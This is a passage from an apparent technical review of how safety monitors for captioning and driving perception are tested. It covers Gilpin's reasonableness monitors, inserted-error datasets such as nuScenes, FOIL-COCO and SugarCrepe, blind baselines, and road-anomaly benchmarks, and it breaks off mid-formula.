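To connect the ratings with detection, the study would have had to compare explanations of correct verdicts with explanations of mistaken ones, which Gilpin's four groups do not allow. If people found the explanations of mistaken verdicts much less convincing, a safety driver could use the explanations to dismiss false alarms. If the ratings were about the same, the explanations might do harm by making people trust the monitor when it was wrong.

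In a later chapter of her thesis, Gilpin makes a similar objection to other people's explanation systems. She argues that a system can give a reasonable explanation for a decision it made by unreasonable rules, so judging explanations only by how reasonable they are can miss faults. This objection applies only partly to her own monitor, because it builds its explanations from the rules it applied. But an explanation of why the monitor flagged a caption doesn't show why the captioner produced it.

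### Captions that are plausible but wrong

The test differs most from real use in the kind of error it contains. All 50 errors in the test set are of the kind the monitor was built to find. Gilpin did not test the monitor on machine-written captions, whose errors, she notes, are often plausible statements about the wrong scene.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of a captioner's errors that are unreasonable, and suppose that the monitor performs as it did in the test. It then catches 84% of the unreasonable errors. It flags plausible but wrong captions only as often as correct ones, which is 20% of the time. Its recall over all errors is therefore:

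recall = 0.84 × u + 0.20 × (1 − u)

If a tenth of the errors are unreasonable, recall is about 26%, and more than two thirds of those catches are accidental. The monitor also flags 20% of correct captions, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of an error, and most alarms would be false as long as the captioner was usually right. If half of the errors are unreasonable, recall is 52%. Nobody can work out u, the share of errors that are unreasonable, from the hand-written set, because Gilpin chose the cases in it.

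The same gap exists for driving plans, though its size is less clear. The 24 cases contain the kind of error a planner makes when it proposes to drive at a pedestrian it has detected. If the planner has not detected the pedestrian, the plan it passes to the monitor looks reasonable.

In *Reasonable perception*, Gilpin, Zaman and colleagues (2018) extended the method to somewhat more realistic input, scene descriptions from a virtual reality environment. Gilpin expected that other applications might need somebody to convert the data into the monitor's format by hand, since her parser might not work on them.

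### What hand-written cases do well

Hand-written cases are poor evidence of how often a monitor will succeed in use, but they help show how it works. Their main advantage is that a researcher can change one detail at a time. The two mailbox sentences differ only in the words "in a hurricane", so if the verdict changes, those words must be the cause. Two real captions nearly always differ in many ways, so a researcher comparing them can only guess which difference mattered.

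Handwritten test cases also guarantee that each rule gets a test. A recording of ordinary driving might contain thousands of green lights but no case in which a pedestrian steps out and the car plans to move anyway. The grid includes this case by design. It can also expose simple programming mistakes, which are easy to make in such rules. In Gilpin's thesis, the pedestrian rule appears with its two outcomes swapped, so that a car complies with the safe-driving policy if there is a pedestrian in its path and violates it if there is not. Gilpin's 2019 published version has the outcomes the right way round. If the running program had contained the swapped rule, the grid would almost certainly have exposed it, and the score would have been below 100%.

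Finally, short sentences make it possible to find the cause of a mistake. Gilpin could trace all 18 mistakes to a component because each sentence was simple enough to follow through the monitor step by step. The breakdown also shows where further work would help most, which an accuracy figure from a large set of real captions would not have shown. Perfecting the parser could raise the score on this set to 86% at most, whereas repairing the links in ConceptNet could raise it to 96%, provided that the repairs caused no new mistakes.

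Some newer monitors use a language model to make the judgement, as Yu and colleagues did in 2026, so they need neither ConceptNet nor a table of constraints. A language model is unlikely to classify a hamburger as an animal, but nobody can trace its mistakes to a single bad link. Pairs of sentences that differ in one phrase are still useful, since they show what changes the verdict even if the reasoning is hidden. The sentences should be new, however. Gilpin published the mailbox example in 2018, so a model's training data may include it along with the expected answer.

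## Errors inserted into correct annotations and captions

A program can create test cases much faster than a person can by inserting errors into correct data. For example, it might relabel a pedestrian as a traffic cone in a driving dataset or replace "dog" with "cat" in a caption. The program also records each change, so nobody has to label the errors by hand. But these errors may differ from the mistakes that a real detector or captioner makes, and they may leave traces that reveal the data was altered.

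### Monitors that check each other

Gilpin used inserted errors to test Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), a system in her thesis that connects several reasonableness monitors. In her simplified self-driving car, one monitor checks the vision software, another checks the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and a third checks the braking, steering and power. She based the system on human committees, whose members can notice and correct each other's bad work.

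ADE first turns each part's output into a short description in a common language. This is easy for vision software, which already produces labels such as "pedestrian". LiDAR produces a cloud of points, which ADE has to convert into statements such as "this object is large and moving". Each monitor then compares its part's description with a set of rules and returns a verdict with reasons. Finally, the explanation synthesizer compares the verdicts and settles any conflicts.

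An "unreasonable" verdict lowers the weight of a part's output but does not discard the output. Suppose the vision software labels something an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, as happened before the fatal Uber crash that Gilpin simulated. The labels contradict each other, but they all indicate that something is there, and the synthesizer can still use this.

To settle conflicts, the synthesizer follows a list of priorities. Passenger safety comes first, followed by the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. A passenger counts as safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no object is a threat, which she defines as follows:

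x is a threat ⇔ x is moving, and x is near the car, and x is large

If the LiDAR reports a large object moving nearby, the safety condition fails, and the synthesizer gives this report more weight than a confused one from the vision software. A lorry that has broken down in the car's lane does not count as a threat under this rule, because it is not moving.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with one perception model for the camera, another for the LiDAR, and a monitor that checks for disagreements between them. In one trial, the LiDAR model gave no label to a poster, so its output did not match the camera model's.

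### Altered labels and sizes in nuScenes

Gilpin inserted her errors into nuScenes mini, a small part of the nuScenes driving dataset with 18,538 annotated objects. In each frame, her program picked half of the objects at random and altered them in one of two ways:

- For a label error, it replaced the object's label with another one, keeping the overall mix of labels the same as in the dataset.
- For a size error, it changed the object's size by a random amount between 0 and 2 standard deviations.

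The size errors were kept small because a car more than 20 metres wide would be too easy to spot. In one label error, a pedestrian was relabelled as a traffic cone, and ADE flagged the cone as "too tall". In another, a car was relabelled as an adult pedestrian, who was then too wide and too deep.

Gilpin tested three versions of ADE. The first has no synthesizer and reports every problem any monitor finds. The second always gives priority to one arbitrarily chosen part of the car, and the third uses the safety priority. The middle columns of the table give her results, averaged over 10 runs with different random errors. The last two columns convert these results using an assumption explained below.

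| Version | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Untouched objects flagged | Altered objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One part always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

Gilpin's three figures add up to 100% in every row, so the false positives and false negatives are shares of all cases. An engineer would want false positives as a share of the untouched cases and false negatives as a share of the altered ones, and both of those rates are higher. If the cases are objects and half of them carry an error, false positives of 4.8% become 9.6% and false negatives of 1.7% become 3.4%, which would give the safety version a recall of 96.6%.

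The thesis does not define "case", but each case is most likely an object. A frame can contain dozens of objects (69 in one of Gilpin's examples), so altering half of them puts errors in practically every frame. If the cases were frames, there would be almost no error-free frames on which a monitor could raise a false alarm.

The improvement from the first row to the third is harder to explain. The version without a synthesizer reports everything the monitors find. A synthesizer that only chose among these reports could remove false alarms but could not find errors that every monitor had missed. Both versions with a synthesizer missed fewer errors, so they must have raised alarms that the first version did not. Gilpin notes that the safety version is more likely to classify threatening objects as erroneous, which may account for its extra alarms. This tendency doesn't explain why the version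 that always prefers one part also missed less than half as many errors as the version without a synthesizer.

### How the choice of errors sets the score

A monitor's score can depend heavily on the size of the inserted errors. Suppose that the widths of cars follow a bell curve, and a monitor flags any car whose width is more than 2 standard deviations from the average. It flags about 5% of untouched cars. If a program adds between 0 and 2 standard deviations to every width, the monitor flags only about 20% of the cars. If the program adds between 4 and 6 instead, the same monitor flags more than 99%.

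Gilpin similarly reports that false positives and false negatives both approach zero when the noise is much larger than 2 standard deviations. She could therefore have reported a nearly perfect score by choosing larger errors, but to her credit she chose ones that were harder to detect. Her 93.5% score thus depends on the noise she chose as well as on the monitor.

Given this calculation, a recall of 96.6% seems surprisingly high for such small size errors. Most of the alterations may have been label errors, or the standard deviation may cover all objects together, from pedestrians to lorries, in which case the noise could make a pedestrian as wide as a car. The thesis contains neither an explanation nor separate scores for label and size errors.

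Label errors also vary in how hard they are to detect. Swapping a label leaves the object's box unchanged, so the monitor can catch the swap by comparing the new label with the box's size. This works well for a pedestrian relabelled as a cone, but it should work much less well for a bicycle relabelled as a motorcycle.

A real detector's mistakes may not contain such a contradiction. If a detector mistakes a distant child for a traffic cone, it will probably draw a box of about the right size for a cone, because it works out both the label and the box from the same few pixels. The label and the size then agree, so the monitor finds no inconsistency. Gilpin's program changed only one of the two, which produced the kind of inconsistency that ADE checks for.

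Her program also altered each object independently, so a large car nearby in daylight was as likely to get an error as a cyclist far away at night. Perception errors tend to cluster on objects that are distant, dark or partly hidden. The monitor's evidence can also be weaker for these objects. Few laser pulses hit a distant or hidden object, so the LiDAR is often least able to correct the camera where camera errors are most likely. A score averaged over randomly chosen objects gives these cases little weight.

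Errors also cluster in time, since a detector that misreads an object in one frame often misreads it in the next. Gilpin distinguishes single-frame errors from errors that last several frames, but she inserted only single-frame errors because the longer ones would have required tracking each object through the video.

### Faults that cause collisions

The ADE test gives every inserted error the same weight, although some errors are far more dangerous than others. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) measured how the danger differs between errors, using a simulated car instead of a monitor. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. The researchers counted collisions in 9,661 runs in which a program changed the information passed from the car's perception system to its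 controls, and in 8,695 runs without these changes.

| Fault | What the controls receive | Odds of a collision, compared with runs without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is absent | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a sector 40° to 60° wide are absent | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift | Vehicle positions are off by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
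| Latency | Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Across all types, the odds were 3.09 times as high. Collisions rose from about 1% of runs to about 4%, which probably understates the danger. In half of the test conditions, the program made only one random draw, at the start of each run, to determine whether to insert the fault. The probability of insertion ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so roughly four in five of these runs had no fault but still counted as runs with one.

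The two most dangerous faults remove vehicles from the data. Neither of Gilpin's alterations does this, because both start from an object that remains in the data. A monitor that checks the labels and sizes of detected objects cannot detect a missing one unless another sensor detects it. ADE was designed to compare sensors, so removing objects from the camera's list while leaving them in the LiDAR data would have tested it well.

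A large error is not necessarily dangerous. Linear drift could make a vehicle seem to be already at the junction or twice as far away as it really was, yet it had no clear effect on collisions. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.68 to 2.74 times. The ranking applies to one junction and a deliberately simple control program, and it might be different on a motorway.

A test like this needs runs with no inserted fault for comparison. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a car may behave unsafely for reasons unrelated to the inserted fault. The simulated car at the junction did so in about one run in a hundred.

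Researchers can also corrupt the raw sensor data and let the perception system produce the errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a toolkit that simulates faults such as a broken camera lens, a dirty sensor window or a misaligned LiDAR. The annotations still describe the actual scene, so the correct answers are known. The resulting errors are also more likely to occur where the perception system is weak, though they are only as realistic as the simulated faults.

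A third approach is to train on inserted errors and test on real ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger et al., 2025) does this for human errors in image annotation. The method deletes some annotations, changes the class of others and adds some for objects that do not exist. A neural network learns to find these changes from the image, the altered annotations and another model's prediction. The researchers report that it also beat earlier methods on real annotation errors in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

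This is better evidence than a test on inserted errors alone, but it has two weaknesses. Penquitt and colleagues used their own method to help find the 459 real errors they released, so the list may omit errors the method cannot detect. They also inserted no errors into Cityscapes objects smaller than 800 pixels, which leaves out many of the distant objects that are easiest to get wrong.

### One wrong noun in a caption

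Researchers have examined inserted errors more closely in captions than in driving data. One reason is that they can easily test whether a program needs the picture to find the errors in a caption by running it on the caption alone.

FOIL-COCO is an early and instructive example. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, replaced one noun in each of nearly 300,000 correct captions from COCO. They took considerable care over it:

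1. They paired nouns from the same broad category, such as "bird" and "dog", or "bicycle" and "motorcycle". This gave 472 pairs made from 73 nouns.
2. They used 256 of the pairs to alter the training captions and the other 216 to alter the test captions, so that a model could not simply memorise the replacements.
3. They replaced a noun only if more than one person had mentioned it when describing the photograph, and only with the name of an object that was not in the photograph's annotations.
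4. From the possible replacements, they chose the one that a captioning model considered most likely.

The altered captions are incorrect but mostly reasonable. A monitor that checks only the text, like Gilpin's, should find little to flag when a caption's bird on a pavement is changed to a dog.

To check this, Shekhar and colleagues trained a "blind" model, which received the captions without the images. It classified 55.6% of captions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught only a quarter of the altered ones. They took this as evidence that altered captions were hard to detect from the wording alone. The best model that also received the image reached 64.1%, and people reached 92.9% by majority vote among three. They concluded that the models failed to combine language and vision.

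Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, classified 89.3% of the captions correctly without the images. Their model was a small neural network whose only input was an unordered list of the words in the caption. When they added a count of the objects annotated in the image, accuracy rose to 96.5%, higher than the human score.

The network had learned which words were likely to be replacements. In 96.56% of cases, the inserted word had the most influence on its output. Splitting the pairs between training and test captions did not prevent this, because a blind model receives only the inserted noun, not the original, and almost all of the 73 nouns served as replacements in both halves of the dataset. If "ball" was often a replacement in the training captions, its presence in a test caption was good evidence that the caption contained an error.

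The high score with object counts is also partly due to how Shekhar and colleagues made the captions. The inserted noun never names an object in the photograph's annotations, so a program can find most errors by checking each noun against those annotations. Madhyastha and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method was still 95.1% accurate when a detector identified the objects instead of human annotators, so it would work on new photographs. It would help detect objects that a captioner invents, but it could not distinguish a man throwing a ball from a man catching one.

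The blind test missed the dataset's bias because the blind model was poor. Madhyastha and colleagues trained a blind model of the same general kind that scored 85.1%, almost 30 points more than the original. According to their paper, FOIL-COCO's creators acknowledged the bias and were working on a fix.

They found no such bias in companion datasets that alter verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions, but errors are much rarer in these. In the adverb set, only 1.9% of the training captions contain one. Monitors trained on so few errors tend to flag very little, and the better of their two models, which also received object counts, caught only 14% of the altered test captions in this set while accepting more than 99% of the correct ones.

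### SugarCrepe's filter

Later benchmarks mostly test whether a model can choose the correct caption for an image over an altered one. The models are often versions of CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that the altered captions in these benchmarks were often absurd ("The grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical, because simple rules had produced them.

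Choosing the caption that a text-only model rated higher beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks in these benchmarks. One of the two text-only models, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates its grammar. Vera does roughly the same job as a reasonableness monitor. A program could therefore score well by detecting unreasonable captions, although the benchmarks were supposed to test whether it could detect incorrect ones.

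Hsieh and colleagues made their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, in three stages. In the first, they asked ChatGPT to alter COCO captions without making them illogical or ungrammatical. In the second, people checked the altered captions against the images and removed any that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" doesn't make a caption wrong if the child is a girl.

Finally, a program removed items until the two text-only models were useless. For each item, it calculated how much each model preferred the correct caption:

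g₁ = Vera(correct) − Vera(altered)

g₂ = Grammar(correct) − Grammar(altered)

These two numbers place the item on a square grid with zero at its centre. The program compared each cell with the one directly opposite and discarded items at random from the fuller cell until both held the same number. If both measures favoured the correct caption by about 0.3 for 500 items, and the altered caption by the same amount for 120, the program would keep 120 of each. Knowing which caption a model scores higher then does not help identify the correct one.

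Both models scored between 49% and 50% on the 7,512 remaining items. The procedure therefore worked as intended, but it would have produced the same scores whatever other clues the captions contained.

The new benchmark exposed a problem with training on inserted errors. Hsieh and colleagues trained a CLIP model to reject captions in which a simple rule had swapped two words. Its accuracy on such captions was 94%, compared with 69% after ordinary training on COCO. On SugarCrepe's more natural swaps, accuracy rose only from 71% to 76%. The model had apparently learned to recognise signs of the rule more than the mistakes themselves. A safety monitor trained on inserted errors could do the same, and a test that used the same insertion method would not reveal it.

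### Whether the repair held

In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 benchmarks and again found blind models that could choose the correct caption in SugarCrepe. The most successful, BlindCap, is a captioning model trained on a large collection of captioned web images and then on COCO. They gave it only the two captions and chose the one to which it assigned the higher probability.

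| Alteration in SugarCrepe | Items | CLIP, with the image | BlindCap, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 1,652 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 788 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 1,406 | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 246 | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 666 | 64.0% | 78.4% |
| Object added | 2,062 | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| Attribute added | 692 | 68.2% | 99.3% |
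| Average of the seven types | | 72.9% | 82.4% |

The CLIP model in the table is small, but a larger one would not have changed the result. The best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested averaged 81.9%, slightly below BlindCap.

The easiest shortcut is to choose the shorter caption, because adding an object or attribute makes a caption longer. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports that this rule is right more than 98% of the time for both types of error. These two types make up over a third of SugarCrepe, so a program that applied the rule to them and guessed on everything else would get about 68% of all items right. The shortcut remained because the filter balanced plausibility and grammar but not length.

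Even on grammar, the filter worked only against the model that Hsieh and colleagues had used. In the audit, that model averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. Udandarao and colleagues also tried two closely related text-only models, which reached 67.8% and 68.5%, and a different one, which reached 79.5%. They trace the problem to the fact that people wrote all the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the altered ones, so any sign of who wrote a caption also reveals the answer.

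The more recent *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) seems to disagree. It runs GPT-2, an older language model, on several benchmarks and finds that the model solves parts of some of them almost perfectly without the image. On SugarCrepe, GPT-2 scores 44.4%, which is below chance, and the paper treats this benchmark as the exception.

The two results are probably compatible. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the score of a caption is the sum of their logarithms:

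log P(caption) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + …

Every term in the sum is negative, so longer captions tend to get lower scores. Dividing the sum by the number of words removes this effect. Udandarao and colleagues scored captions both ways with LLaMA, another language model. On captions with an added object, its accuracy was 92.0% with the sum and 16.3% with the average per word. Weighted by the number of items of each type, the per-word results give LLaMA an overall accuracy of about 45%, almost the same as GPT-2's.

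That average covers a wide range, from 16.3% for added objects to 71.5% for swapped attributes. A blind model that scores far below chance reveals a shortcut just as one that scores far above chance does. For added objects, choosing the caption that the model considers *less* likely would be right 83.7% of the time.

Researchers still use SugarCrepe. *BEiTScore* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether a model that rates captions can detect invented objects and attributes, a task close to a safety monitor's. *BEiTScore*'s results on added details are difficult to interpret without the blind scores for comparison.

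### Checking a test set for shortcuts

The most direct check is a blind baseline, a program that has to find the errors without the evidence they are supposed to require. If it succeeds, a monitor's score on the same set does little to show that the monitor used that evidence. Even if it fails, a better program may still find a shortcut, as happened with FOIL-COCO.

A successful blind baseline also doesn't prove that a monitor used the shortcut. CLIP was correct for only 68% of the captions with an added attribute, so it was not just picking the shorter caption, which would have been correct over 98% of the time.

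The right blind baseline depends on the monitor's job. Reading only the text is a shortcut for a monitor that should compare a caption with its picture, but a reasonableness monitor works only from the text. It therefore needs a different baseline, such as a program that sees only the subject of the sentence.

The ADE results include no blind baseline, but it would be easy to build one that received only the altered labels and sizes, with no camera or LiDAR data. If the program that inserted the errors always increased an object's size, as the range of 0 to 2 standard deviations suggests, the baseline could do better than chance by flagging objects that were large for their label. It could also flag sizes with too many decimal places, unless the program rounded them.

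Some tests are designed to remove textual clues to the answer rather than search for them. Udandarao and colleagues recommend matching several images with several captions, as in Winoground, a benchmark of 400 items with two images and two captions each. Each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other, so a model cannot work out the answer from the text alone. Every item needs a suitable second image, which is much harder to obtain than a second caption.

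SugarCrepe++ extends SugarCrepe by adding a second correct caption in different words. A model succeeds only if it ranks both correct captions above the altered one, so guessing succeeds a third of the time instead of half. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefers SugarCrepe++ because a model can no longer rely on differences in wording alone, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) advises caution with results on the original SugarCrepe. Many models train on COCO and may already have seen the correct captions, a problem that the first paper raises and that affects both benchmarks.

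A second check is to match correct and altered captions for plausibility. Its main limit is that it covers only what someone thought to measure. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to make the check stricter by giving each correct caption four altered versions and examining the one whose fluency a language model scores as closest to the correct caption's. The paper argues that if the model cannot separate this version from the correct caption, it cannot reliably pick the correct caption out of all five.

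This is a sensible precaution, but a small average difference in fluency can still help identify the correct caption. If the correct caption is always slightly more fluent, a program that picks the most fluent caption will always be right. Reporting how often such a program is right would be more convincing than reporting the size of the difference.

Matching can also remove errors that a monitor will encounter. Captioners may sometimes write absurd captions, and a monitor that catches them by their absurdity is useful. Removing all such errors makes the set a fairer test of whether a monitor uses the picture, but a worse guide to how many errors it will catch.

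The third check is to insert several types of error and report the results for each type separately. The length shortcut in SugarCrepe is obvious from the separate scores but can't be seen in the average. Separate scores for label and size errors would also have made the ADE results much easier to interpret. However, even with more types, someone still has to choose which ones to include. SugarCrepe has more than eight times as many added objects as swapped objects because of how the benchmark was made. A captioner's own errors may have a very different mix, or include miscounted people and misread signs, which none of the seven types is designed to cover.

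## Road images containing unusual objects

Researchers can also give the model an input that it is bound to get wrong, rather than altering its output. Driving software often includes a segmentation model, which assigns a label such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel of a camera image. Models trained on Cityscapes usually choose from 19 such labels, with no option for "none of these". In an example from *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), a model labels a tiger as a person with high confidence.

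The monitor is meant to flag unusual objects in road images. It scores how unusual each pixel is, and researchers compare the scores with an outline of the object. They therefore need images in which they know exactly where the unusual objects are.

### Pasted, placed and collected objects

The main test sets differ in how the unusual objects got into the images. The last column of the table gives the share of scored pixels that belong to these objects.

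| Test set | Source of the objects | Test images | Types of object | Unusual pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into street scenes | 1,000 | 12 | 2.4% |
| Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 1,203 | 9 | 0.8% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 26 | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Photographed on real roads | 327 | 31 | 0.3% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Found in an existing driving dataset | 810 | 3 | 1.0% |

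For Fishyscapes Static, a program cuts objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of general photographs and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and positions. It records which pixels it has changed, so nobody has to label them by hand. Fishyscapes Web does the same with objects newly downloaded from the internet. Blum and colleagues designed it to change every three months so that developers could not tune their monitors to a fixed set of objects.

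Lost and Found, a dataset from 2016, shows small hazards on streets and car parks in Germany, filmed with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Its test images are video frames from only 13 scenes, so many are nearly identical. The original labels treat children and bicycles as unusual objects, although Cityscapes contains both. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children and bicycles, kept only some of the remaining frames, and labelled the whole image instead of just the road and the objects. Their version has 100 public images and 275 hidden ones.

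Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) made two datasets for more variety in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. RoadAnomaly21 consists of web photographs, each showing a different scene. RoadObstacle21 consists mostly of photographs they took themselves, with stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, sometimes at night or in snow. At least three people reviewed each image's labels, which are private.

A cheaper option is to search existing driving data, which is how the CODA dataset was built. BDD-Anomaly treats three object classes from the driving dataset BDD100K as unusual. Its scenes are real and cover varied weather, but its unusual objects vary little, and Chan and colleagues report several labelling mistakes.

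All of these sets exclude some pixels from scoring. RoadObstacle21 excludes everything outside the road, about 60% of each image. This suits a test of obstacle detection, because a strange object in a front garden is rarely a hazard. But a monitor in a car would also have to work out where the road is, and false alarms over shopfronts, which don't count in the test, might then matter.

### From pasted objects to photographed ones

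Researchers usually report two measures. The first, *average precision*, is the monitor's precision averaged over all levels of recall as the alarm threshold falls. Scoring pixels at random gives an average precision equal to the share of unusual pixels. The second is the false alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor catches 95% of the unusual pixels.

Blum and colleagues tested several monitors on pasted and photographed objects. These are some of the results for average precision, in per cent:

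| Monitor | Pasted (Static) | Pasted (Web, March 2019) | Pasted (Web, June 2019) | Photographed (Lost and Found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Model's own confidence | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Extra "other" class | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Bayesian | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 |
| Embedding density | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |

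The model's own confidence is the probability it gives its chosen label. The extra class is a twentieth label, trained on the parts of Cityscapes that fit none of the other 19. The Bayesian monitor runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and checks whether the results agree. The Dirichlet monitor relies on a model trained to spread its probabilities evenly across the labels when a pixel is unfamiliar, in a way that differs from ordinary doubt. Embedding density estimates how common the model's internal values for a pixel were in training, and flags pixels with rare values.

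The monitors' ranking is very different here. Embedding density fell from first on Static to near the bottom on Lost and Found, while the Dirichlet monitor rose from fourth of these five to first.

The scores fell partly because unusual pixels are about eight times rarer in Lost and Found, and precision drops with prevalence. The false alarm rate does not depend on prevalence, but it also rose for nearly every monitor. It went from 17% to 47% for embedding density and from 16% to 39% for the Bayesian monitor. The extra class held up best, going from 19% to 22%. Even at that rate, only about one flagged pixel in 80 would belong to an unusual object.

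The Dirichlet monitor shows why both measures are needed. It had by far the best average precision on the photographs, but to catch 95% of the unusual pixels it had to flag 47% of the ordinary ones, more than any other monitor for which Blum and colleagues report this rate. It evidently gave some unusual pixels very high scores and others low ones.

The two sets differ in more than pasting. The objects in Lost and Found are much smaller, and its car parks and industrial streets look unlike the city streets in Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues attribute the lower scores to both differences.

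### Traces of editing

A pasted object can stand out because its outline is too sharp, its colours come from a different camera, or it lacks the blur and noise of the surrounding image. A monitor could then score well by detecting the editing without recognising that the object is unusual, much as text-only models found altered captions by their wording.

To keep monitors from detecting the objects through signs of editing, Blum and colleagues softened the objects' borders, matched their brightness and colours to the background and added colour noise. For the June 2019 version of Fishyscapes Web, they added motion blur, blur that depends on distance and the glow of an overexposed photograph. They also added artificial fog to some of the Static backgrounds so that nobody could find the objects by comparing the image with the Cityscapes original. They included Lost and Found partly to identify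 monitors that respond to editing.

The changes made between March and June had a large effect on the embedding density monitor, whose average precision fell from 78.9% to 41.9% and whose false alarm rate at 95% recall rose from 9% to 47%. The extra-class and Bayesian monitors, which had been well behind it in March, overtook it. Blum and colleagues attribute the decline to their better editing and conclude that embedding density monitors are sensitive to visual appearance.

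The objects also changed between March and June, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But harder objects would probably have lowered the other scores too, and those scores rose. A more direct check would be to paste familiar objects, such as cars and pedestrians, into the scenes in the same way. If a monitor flagged pasted cars as often as pasted cows, it would be detecting the pasting rather than the unusual object.

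### Scores on different photographs

Photographs leave no editing traces, but scores on them vary just as much. Chan and colleagues ran the same monitors on four sets of real images, again measuring average precision in per cent:

| Monitor | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found (whole image) | Lost and Found (road only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
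| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 57.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 81.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.3 | 77.9 |

Image resynthesis reconstructs the photograph from what the model recognised and compares the result with the original. SynBoost is a related method. The maximised-entropy monitor trains the model to make uncertain predictions about unfamiliar things, using additional images of them.

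Embedding density scored 61.7% on one dataset of small objects on German roads but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which shows small objects on German and Swiss roads. The monitor probably scored so low because it was flagging the road itself. Chan and colleagues explain that many road surfaces in RoadObstacle21 differ from those in Cityscapes, which makes monitors based on Cityscapes statistics less reliable.

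The two Lost and Found columns use different images from the same dataset, but differ mainly in which pixels count. When catching 95% of the unusual pixels, image resynthesis had a false alarm rate of 9% if only the road and the objects on it counted, and 30% if buildings and other background counted too.

These results date from 2021, so the scores are a poor guide to current monitors. The best monitor's 85% on RoadObstacle21 also overstates how well it worked. Pixel scores favour large objects, so Chan and colleagues counted whole obstacles as well. When a detection required the overlap between a flagged region and an obstacle to exceed half of their combined area, the maximised-entropy monitor found 211 of 388 obstacles and flagged 158 false regions. They set its threshold to maximise pixel F1 on the test set, which nobody could do for a car on the road. They warn that a good score does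 not guarantee safety, since the images cover only a tiny part of what might appear on a road.

### Novelty and error

All of these datasets label unusual objects, but a safety monitor has to detect the model's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that unusual inputs and model errors differ enough to make novelty scores misleading.

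They define the scope of a model *f* as all the inputs on which its answer *f*(*x*) equals the true answer Ω(*x*):

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect safety monitor raises an alarm exactly when the model would handle an input incorrectly, while a perfect novelty detector raises one when the input is outside the distribution of the training data. The sets of inputs they accept overlap, but even a perfect novelty detector can raise false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and miss failures on familiar ones.

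The edge of the training distribution is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These numbers don't determine when an image becomes unfamiliar. If images counted as unfamiliar from the first step, a perfect novelty detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one at that step.

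In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two neural networks on each pairing, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, were brightened, blurred or pixelated, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the familiar and unfamiliar labels as its outputs, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

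The detector's median recall was below 93% for new kinds of object, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more when images were degraded or maliciously altered. Its precision was 100% for new kinds of object, because a network without the right label can't be correct. Precision was much lower for degraded and maliciously altered images.

The figure of 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the mix. Let q be their share, and e the network's error rate on familiar images. If the network gets every unfamiliar image wrong, the recall of a perfect novelty detector is:

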